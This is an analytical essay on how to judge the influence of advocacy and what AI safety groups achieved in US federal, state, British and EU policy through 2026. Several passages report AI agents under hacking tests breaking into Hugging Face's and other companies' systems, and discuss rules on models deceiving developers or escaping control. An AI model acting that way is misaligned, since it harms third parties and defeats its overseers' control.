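Public campaigns try to influence politicians by persuading voters. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign calls, visits and mail before American general elections, and their best estimate of the effect on how people voted was zero. Longer conversations did somewhat better. In trials they published in 2020, canvassers talked to people at their doors about immigration, listened without judging, and exchanged personal stories. This shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations,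 enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile, and the change lasted at least four months. Canvassers who used arguments alone had no detectable effect.

Sometimes a message that persuades people also discourages them from acting. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes two experiments in which the political scientists Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Some emails also warned that it would threaten the reader's food supply or health. The warnings increased readers' support for environmental policy but cut the number who signed a petition by 15% (food) and 13% (health). The explanation reported by Magee, who runs an education advocacy group, is that frightened people become less generous with their time and money.

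This result is awkward for groups like PauseAI and ControlAI, whose message is that AI might kill everyone. Their warnings could raise concern in polls while leading fewer people to write to their representatives. But a threat to people's groceries may affect them differently from a threat to the whole species, so the result is a reason for these groups to test their emails rather than to stop warning people.

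It seems easier to get more out of existing supporters. In a trial by Hahrie Han, also in Magee's digest, a health-care reform group asked its 3,750 members to sign a pledge. Of those who got a standard email, 3.7% signed, compared with 11.0% of those whose email repeated their own earlier words.

### Why it's hard to say who caused a policy

Outside these experiments, nobody assigns lobbyists at random. Kalla and Broockman explain how this can mislead researchers in either direction. Groups tend to give money to politicians who already agree with them, so gifts and friendly votes will go together even if the gifts have no effect. Or groups may concentrate on politicians whose support is uncertain and ignore their reliable supporters. The politicians who receive the most attention will then vote with the group less often than those it ignores, even if the gifts do win votes.

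Several groups usually push for the same policy, which makes credit hard to divide even when everyone knows the facts. Suppose two groups each brief a senator, and either briefing would have been enough to change the senator's vote. Neither group has any counterfactual impact, because the vote would have changed without it, yet together they changed the vote. If the senator needed both briefings, each group can truthfully claim the whole vote, and a donor who adds up the claims will count one vote twice.

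Successes are also rare but large. If a good group has a 5% chance each year of winning an important law that would otherwise fail, there is a 60% chance that it will have won nothing after ten years (0.95¹⁰), the same record as a useless group. Meanwhile, a useless group that happened to endorse a popular bill that passed can claim a victory. Waiting another year or two for results won't let a donor tell the two apart.

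People who know what happened often have reasons to misdescribe it. Charities need to impress their funders. A senator would rather say a bill was their own idea than a think tank's, and an official who wants to stay on good terms with an institute may exaggerate how useful its report was. Some effective advocates keep quiet about their role, because claiming credit would annoy the politician who is meant to receive it.

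In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt conclude from problems like these that judging advocacy is a skill, more like an intelligence analyst's than a laboratory scientist's. An evaluator needs to know the people involved and which of them to believe. Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge organisations rather than single campaigns, by asking whether a group adapts well when circumstances change and whether others in the field respect it. They also want funders to spread their grants, since most campaigns will fail for reasons nobody could control.

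This advice is sensible for a large foundation whose staff know Washington well. A small donor has to trust someone else's judgement, and in AI governance that mostly means trusting one of a few funders whose staff know the same people. Reputations can also be wrong across a whole field if its members share a mistaken view about what works.

### Better and worse evidence of influence

Evaluators have more systematic methods for studying single cases, such as process tracing. A researcher writes down what evidence they would expect to find if an organisation had caused a decision, and what they would expect if it hadn't, then checks which evidence exists. Some evidence must be present if the claim is true, but does little to confirm it. For example, if a think tank shaped a clause in a law, somebody in government must have come across its work before the clause was written. If nobody had,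 the claim is false, but contact alone proves little, since officials read widely and meet many people. Other evidence is hard to explain unless the claim is true, such as an unusual definition that appears word for word in both the think tank's memo and the law.

To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose a donor thinks there is a 20% chance that the think tank was responsible for the clause. A meeting with the drafters would be 95% likely if it was responsible and 60% likely if it wasn't. Learning that the meeting took place would raise the donor's estimate only to 28%, while learning that it didn't would lower it to 3%. Matching text would be 40% likely if the think tank was responsible and 2% likely if it wasn't, so finding it would raise the estimate from 20% to 83%.

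Contribution analysis, developed by John Mayne, is less demanding. An evaluator sets out the organisation's theory of change, gathers evidence for each link in it, considers what else could explain the result, and looks again at the weakest links. The evaluator usually concludes that the organisation plausibly did or did not contribute. This can help an organisation improve, but a donor needs to know how much it contributed, because twenty groups could all have contributed to the same law.

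The Nunn-Lugar story from the last section holds up fairly well under this scrutiny because Senator Nunn credited the report. He and Lugar might still have acted without it. The table below is ordered roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| An official document cites the group's paper | Staff often add citations after a decision, to support it |
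| The group met or briefed the decision-makers | Busy officials meet many people and forget most of them |
| The policy matches what the group had asked for | Others may have asked for it too, or the group may have asked for what was already likely |
| The law contains the group's text word for word | The legislator may have decided to act first and looked for wording later |
| The official who made the decision says that the group changed it | Officials can be polite or forgetful, so this counts for more when they have nothing to gain |
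| In a similar case where the group wasn't active, the decision went the other way | The two cases may differ in other ways, unless someone chose between them at random |

Claims from different rows can support each other. Matching text and a frank account from the legislator's aide would together be stronger evidence than either alone. A long list of meetings is still weak evidence.

### What carries over to AI

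Most of the experiments tested cheap measures with few opponents, such as reminder letters, student aid and help for veterans. Strict limits on advanced AI would cost large companies money, and those companies lobby. A mayor can order reminder letters without anyone else's approval, whereas a federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and usually needs the president's signature. A city can also check whether a letter works by counting how many people paid their fines, but officials will never be able to observe whether a testing law prevented an extinction. So the Brazilian result probably overstates, perhaps by a lot, what an AI policy briefing would achieve.

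There are also reasons to think AI policy might be easier to influence. Many politicians haven't yet taken a firm position on AI, and information may sway undecided people more. But this was probably truer a few years ago, before so many legislators had begun drafting AI bills.

The findings about inertia and messengers seem more likely to carry over, because they concern how offices work and whom people trust rather than the content of any policy. Magee describes an experiment by the political scientist Adam Berinsky in which a false rumour about "death panels" cut support for President Obama's health-care law from 51% to 42%. A correction from a prominent Republican raised support to 48%, while one from a prominent Democrat coincided with a further fall, to 37%. People seem to believe those who speak against their own side's interest. If so, an AI company head who asks for strict rules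 may persuade legislators better than a charity can, unless they suspect the rules would mainly burden the company's rivals.

AI governance groups could produce better evidence themselves. ControlAI's staff can't brief every legislator in the same month, so they could randomise the order and check whether the legislators they briefed early spoke publicly about the danger sooner. The trial would cost little but would only detect fairly large effects. If 10% of legislators would have spoken up anyway and a briefing raised this to 20%, the group would need about 400 legislators to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. The House of Commons, with 650 members, is big enough for that. If the briefing added only 4 percentage points, as the staffer did in the veterans experiment, the group would need about 2,000.

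## What have they changed in US federal policy?

Congress has never passed a law regulating the most powerful AI systems, so AI governance organisations have won no federal statute. But they have taken part in several large federal fights over AI since 2023 and were on the winning side at least once.

### President Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Much of it dealt with discrimination, consumer protection, jobs and immigration. The part most relevant to existential risk required developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations), how they were protecting it, and what their safety tests had found. Probably no model on the market had used that much computing power yet. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

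RAND seems to have had some influence on the order. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He was praising his own organisation, so this is not independent evidence. But he had worked in Biden's White House until 2022 and knew roughly when the order would come out, which suggests he had real access. RAND's contribution is less clear, because "informed" could mean anything from drafting a clause to sending a memo.

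The threshold is a more specific clue. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and many co-authors, some of whom worked for AI companies, gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of where a regulator might set the threshold. The order used the same number three months later. This is weaker evidence than finding a think tank's wording in a law, because 10²⁶ is a round number slightly above the computation used to train the largest models of 2023. An official who wanted to cover only the next generation could easily have chosen it without reading the paper.

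Biden would probably have issued some order on AI anyway. ChatGPT had made AI a major political topic, and in July 2023 the White House had persuaded seven companies to promise safety testing. RAND and GovAI are more likely to have affected the order's reporting rules than the decision to issue one.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By then, officials had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but hadn't finalised it. Reports alone could not have stopped a dangerous model, so the order's direct effect on existential risk was probably small. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations has outlasted it, appearing in both the main House bill on frontier AI and a Utah bill that failed this year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

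Some people in the AI safety community think the order did more harm than good. It placed rules about catastrophic dangers beside measures on discrimination and other partisan issues, which may have led Republicans to see AI safety as part of a Democratic programme. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order and accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. These critics also fault the groups' methods, arguing that people who feared extinction should have made that case in public instead of quietly helping officials with a broader agenda.

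Defenders can reply that Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders on the same day, so he might well have revoked a narrower one too. RAND also did not decide what else went into the document. There is now little sign of the split between the parties among voters. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who favours much stricter rules, reported in November 2026 that four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development, including almost 80% of Republicans. Several Republican senators, among them Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have led efforts to regulate AI.

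This weakens the charge but doesn't refute it. Today's agreement may be a reaction to this year's accidents, and the order could still have made Republicans less cooperative in 2024 and 2025. But the parties might have divided over AI in those years even without the order, since many technology investors backed Trump and opposed regulation.

### The safety institute

Two days after Biden signed the order, his administration announced an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department. Its staff would test new models and write guidance, but they had no power to block a model or force a company to hand one over. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their models before release.

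The Trump administration kept the institute but took "safety" out of its name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. This autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

Non-profits supplied the institute with staff and political support. Paul Christiano, who had founded a non-profit for alignment research, led the institute's safety work. In October 2024 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a technology trade association organised a letter in which more than 60 companies and other bodies asked Congress to make the institute permanent. Congress didn't do so. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law, according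 to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Without these groups, the government would probably still have set up an office to test AI models, although it might have had fewer staff who worried about losing control of AI. Britain had announced a similar institute a few days before the US did, and large AI companies wanted a federal tester, as they still do. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

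The centre is now in poor condition. AP reported in November that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10 million a year, less than GovAI spent in 2025 and about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its reports on AI systems.

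Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had described a plan in October to move three senior officials there. Critics fear the White House will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think staff closer to the president will have more influence and perhaps a larger budget.

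The centre still takes part in the administration's voluntary testing of models before release. So an office that safety groups supported survived a change of president and is doing some of the work they wanted. But it can't stop a release, and as long as it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its tests have made any model safer.

### The moratorium on state laws

The groups' clearest federal success was defensive, which is consistent with Baumgartner's study of lobbying. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. The Senate then had to decide whether to keep the moratorium.

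Senator Blackburn of Tennessee had objected to the moratorium, but on Sunday 29 June she agreed a compromise with its main supporter, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. They would shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws that protected children or stopped people copying a performer's likeness. According to *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, published in Transformer that week, LawAI produced an analysis late on Sunday which found that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about, and several advocacy groups passed it to Senate leaders on Monday.

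Other people were lobbying Blackburn too. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, reportedly called her office at about the same time. Davis also claims to have urged Trump not to endorse the compromise. Late on Monday Blackburn abandoned it and backed an amendment to remove the moratorium. Cruz then gave up as well, and the Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July.

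The evidence that LawAI mattered is unusually good. Its analysis addressed the exact condition on which Blackburn had agreed to the deal, appeared the night before she changed her mind, and gave her a reason to do so. Hashim thinks she might not have changed her mind without the campaigning of Encode, ARI, LawAI and others. But either that campaigning or hearing from Bannon and Davis might have been enough on its own, as in the example of the two groups briefing one senator.

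It is also uncertain whether her vote decided the matter. Democrats held 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans to remove the moratorium, and a few Republicans besides her had already come out against it. The final 99 votes for removal are weak evidence of how close the fight had been, since senators had no reason to defend a provision that its sponsor had dropped.

Hashim also doubted that the result was a victory for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium that exempted the laws on children and performers, and many of the groups on the winning side cared about those laws rather than extinction. He guessed that the Senate would have passed a moratorium limited to rules on extreme risks, such as SB 1047, a California bill on large models that the governor vetoed in 2024. On his account, safety groups usually lose unless stronger allies want the same thing.

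Supporters could accept all of this and still think the money well spent, because LawAI's analysis cost very little and a five-year moratorium would have blocked state AI laws, including those on frontier AI. How much the moratorium's defeat was worth depends on what the states have done since. Federal attempts to limit state AI laws have also continued. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

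### The Trahan-Obernolte draft

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, but also frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In exchange for the loss of state laws, the draft offered federal rules on the systems that safety groups worry about most, whereas the 2025 moratorium had offered nothing.

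The main safety groups still opposed the draft. One of them complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI also ran advertisements against Trahan. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it too. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, which they warned technology companies would use in court to strike down state laws.

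In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argued that the groups were throwing away real gains. He wrote that the draft would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and given CAISI more money and authority. He expected safety groups to find the bargain difficult, since they had good reasons to distrust preemption, but he saw a campaign that ignored the safety provisions. ARI's advertisements linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with images of a candlelit vigil for dead children.

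Leicht thinks the groups had made two bets. The first was that growing public concern would lead to a better bill later. The second was to commit to the broad alliance that defeated the moratorium, which included child-safety groups, unions and right-wing populists. Most of these allies would never give up state laws in return for rules on extreme risks. Leicht calls both bets reasonable but worries about their effect on politicians. One who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the alliance on copyright or privacy might now expect hostile advertisements for proposing a compromise.

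He also admits that he is biased because he liked the draft, and that it would almost certainly have failed anyway. The groups therefore probably didn't prevent a law. They may have frightened off a few sponsors, but nobody can count how many.

On 23 July Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their protections for children and their general laws. If the Commerce Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", they could issue an emergency order to suspend a model or stop a company from using it internally, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill has 11 further sponsors from both parties, and Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising it.

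This bill is close to a test of Hashim's guess about the moratorium, because it would remove state rules on frontier AI while sparing the laws that child-safety groups care about. It has not passed, which counts slightly against his guess, though opinion has changed a lot since 2025 and the FRONTIER Act would replace the state rules with federal ones.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of another version, in which the federal rules would be a minimum and states could keep stricter laws (known as floor preemption). It would also require more reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

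So far, waiting looks like the right choice, because the bill on offer in December is stricter than the one in June. But a weaker law might do some good, and the strict bill will do none if Trump vetoes it. If the strict bill would reduce the risk three times as much as the weak one, holding out for it is worthwhile only if it is at least a third as likely to become law. Delay is also more dangerous if dangerous systems arrive soon. Wiblin thinks companies may be able to fully automate AI research as early as 2027, in which case a good law in 2029 would come too late.

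### Anthropic's draft bill

In October the safety groups criticised Anthropic, a company they had often agreed with, over a draft federal bill it had been circulating to lawmakers. Politico published the draft on 16 October. The groups objected to the bill's high bar for blocking a model, which the second section described, but they had other objections too.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies, but Anthropic's draft set no standards for the evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft also did not let the Commerce Department set standards later, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. But Hashim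 thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

Critics were angriest about who could stop a model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to order it, and the court would weigh the harm an order would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. Orders would also expire after 45 days, as Wiblin explained in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* on 3 November. He wasn't sure the court would consider a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year "imminent" enough. The draft also seemed to take away states' own power to halt a dangerous model, although a drafting gap left that clause without effect. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general go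 to the court too, so that stopping a model wouldn't depend on one cabinet member.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that some members of Congress won't vote for any AI law unless it limits other regulation, and that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted. Wiblin saw another, understandable motive in Anthropic's quarrels with the Trump administration, since officials with wide powers over AI might use those powers against the company.

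Within three days of the leak, Cimino conceded that the language on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, also reported the promise. This is good evidence of influence, because the company was answering these critics and had shown no sign of changing the text before they complained. But the result was small. By early November Anthropic had offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down, but not to let states halt a model themselves. The draft was also only one of several proposals before Congress, so a better version may never affect any AI system.

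### Organisations or accidents?

The biggest change in federal politics this year followed events that no governance organisation planned. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin believes these two events did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. He has no measurement for this, but as an advocate he has little reason to play down the work of advocates.

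The successive proposals on state laws show roughly when the change happened.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Most AI laws for five years, except some on children and performers | Nothing new |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on AI development for three years | Undergo audits every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | Undergo audits, report incidents, obey emergency orders |
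| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Rules in much the same areas, and apparently the power to halt a model | Test models, publish safety plans, admit outside evaluators |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | As in the FRONTIER Act, with more reporting and rules on self-improvement |

Trahan and Obernolte published the first draft of their bill five weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face, so the accidents can't explain why the bill existed, but they could explain much of what came later. Safety groups objected to preemption in June, and Trahan kept it in July. She gave way in November, when the groups' arguments had hardly changed but there had been months of news about rogue agents and her party had easily won an election.

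On 16 September, ARI (2026), Encode, the Future of Life Institute and many others wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent evaluation of models, and a federal floor that left states free to go further. Trahan's outline two months later included the floor. But the signatories also included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, and state lawmakers wanted the same thing, so its inclusion doesn't show that the safety groups persuaded her. The signatories also relied on the summer's accidents and whistleblowers to make their case.

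The White House also acted, but not in the way the groups had asked. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their AI systems work as intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking others. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding". But nobody can enforce it, and AP found that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies.

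The timing suggests that accidents and company leaders produced the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. The safety groups had told the Senate two weeks earlier that voluntary commitments were not enough.

The organisations are still useful, even though accidents matter more. An accident makes politicians want to act, but they still have to work out what to do. After the Hugging Face attack, lawmakers could take up a bill that already contained audits and emergency powers, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, could investigate what the agents had done. Dafoe and Muehlhauser recommended this kind of preparation. Wiblin doesn't expect Congress to adopt rules as strict as he wants without another shock, and he urges people to draft good legislation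 now, while they still have time to think.

Donors will struggle to judge how much this preparation mattered, because preparation looks valuable after a shock whether or not it was. Trahan and Obernolte largely copied state laws, so some of the credit for their text belongs to whoever shaped those laws. Congress also employs its own lawyers, and companies are willing to supply drafts, as Anthropic did. Without the non-profits, Congress would probably still have had bills to consider after the summer, though they might have looked more like Anthropic's draft.

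### What the new Congress may pass

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get those votes.

A presidential veto is a much bigger obstacle. If every member votes, overriding one takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to defy Trump. He has called the idea that AI will take over a "hoax", according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, and claims that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In October he formed the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that has 120 days to report on risks and on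 what the government should do, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Its report might show whether Trump has softened, but the force's leader, Jay Clayton, has stressed the danger of not being first.

The most ambitious proposals therefore have little chance for now. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency could protect the public. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act is less ambitious, but its floor preemption denies the White House and the technology industry what they most wanted from a federal law. Trahan may also find it harder to attract other Republicans if Obernolte drops out.

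Wiblin sees better prospects for measures that both parties already like. These could include protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, compulsory incident reports to Congress, and stronger security to stop China stealing models. Both parties also support tighter export controls on chips, which members of Congress are trying to add to the annual defence bill. Congressional committees can hold hearings without the president's consent, and can make company staff testify under oath about what their companies are training and which test results the companies have kept private.

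Congress could also put money for CAISI into one of the spending bills that Trump can't easily veto. Matching the British institute's budget would cost about $70 million a year more than the centre gets now. That's a small sum by federal standards, but it would lead to more independent testing only if the White House lets the centre's staff do their work. OpenAI is also asking for the centre to get more money, so even if the funding rises, a donor who paid a safety group to lobby for it would find it hard to know whether the group made the difference.

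## What have they changed in American states, Britain and the European Union?

Since the Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models.

### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Encode sponsored it with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a safety non-profit, and Economic Security California Action, which works mostly on economic policy. In California, a bill's sponsors are the organisations that ask a legislator to introduce it, and they often help to write it. This makes non-profits' involvement much easier to show than in Washington.

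The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was stricter than any frontier AI law that a state has passed since. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan precise enough for an outsider to check. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a model covered by the bill.

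Muehlhauser had included audits, incident reports, tighter security and a means of shutdown in his list of tentative ideas the year before. The sponsors may not have taken them from him, since the same ideas were circulating widely. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, which shows that the field's proposals could get through a legislature.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. Other critics disliked the fixed computing threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that it could eventually cover routine models while missing dangerous ones trained more efficiently.

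### What industry removed from SB 53

Newsom wrote in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier models. They reported in June 2025. The following month, Senator Scott Wiener used their recommendations to expand SB 53, until then a modest bill, into a transparency measure for the largest AI companies, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Encode and Economic Security California Action were again among the sponsors, this time with the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

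Under SB 53, a developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But the law sets no standard for the plan, so a company with a weak plan can comply by following it.

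The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed what legislators had cut from the bill "to address opposition concerns". Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer, leaving another department to make recommendations. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

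Legislators also removed protection for contractors who report dangers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised how few people the final law protects. The law covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who notices a danger while doing other work may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report lawbreaking, but a company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law.

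SB 53's narrower definition of an incident is probably the cut that matters most for loss of control. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test this July, nobody died, so OpenAI may well have had no duty to report it to California. SB 1047's broader definition included the critical failure of a developer's technical controls, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, which seems to fit the break-in much better.

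### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it to resemble the law California had enacted. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

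Illinois followed this summer with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it has the same definitions as the other two laws and most of the same duties. The one big addition is that large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. The law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the reports.

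| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Required means of shutdown | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
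| Whistleblower protection | Broad | Some employees | None | Some employees, with stronger internal reporting |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeats | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The parts that survived mostly require companies to disclose information. States did not get the proposed powers to stop a model or to punish a company heavily for causing harm. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic currently takes in about every eight minutes.

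Audits are the exception, since Illinois adopted them after the sponsors had failed to secure them in California. Illinois's conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent the race to the cheapest audit that Charlie Bullock predicted Anthropic's draft would cause, but nobody will know whether they work until at least 2028.

### How much credit the groups deserve

In California, the legislature's documents list Encode and its partners as sponsors of both bills. That is better evidence than a think tank's claim to have briefed somebody, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the sponsors. Wiener was keen to regulate AI, and Newsom needed an alternative after the veto. Anthropic also supported SB 53, which made it harder for other companies to call the bill unworkable.

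Without the sponsors, California would probably have passed a law later, and perhaps a somewhat weaker one. Credit for the New York and Illinois laws is harder to assign. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 inspired both, and if so, whoever caused SB 53 deserves some credit for all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers think the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will sell the same models everywhere. Members of Congress have since borrowed heavily from these laws. That is a lot of influence from one bill for groups with budgets of a few million dollars.

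But the bill may not have required much that was new. Anthropic said SB 53 would simply formalise what it and other companies already did, according to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025). If so, the law's benefit comes from pushing careless companies to catch up and stopping companies from abandoning these practices later.

One week in July 2026 provides a little evidence of whether California's SB 53 influences AI companies, because two with poor reputations for safety released new models. Meta published an evaluation report covering tests for biological and chemical misuse, hacking and loss of control, which Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* called commendably transparent. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.5 with no safety information. SB 53 did not influence SpaceXAI. It may have influenced Meta, though Meta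 might have changed for its own reasons.

The laws also have critics on the other side. Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI warned that it could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", referring to a 1970 environmental law that many people blame for California's housing shortage because it allows long court battles over new buildings. An analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the bill punished missing paperwork rather than actual harm. That is a fair description of a transparency law, but the industry had lobbied for this version instead of SB 1047, which would have punished harm. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

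### Does California enforce its law?

Outsiders have accused companies of breaking SB 53 at least three times this year. In February the Midas Project, a small non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

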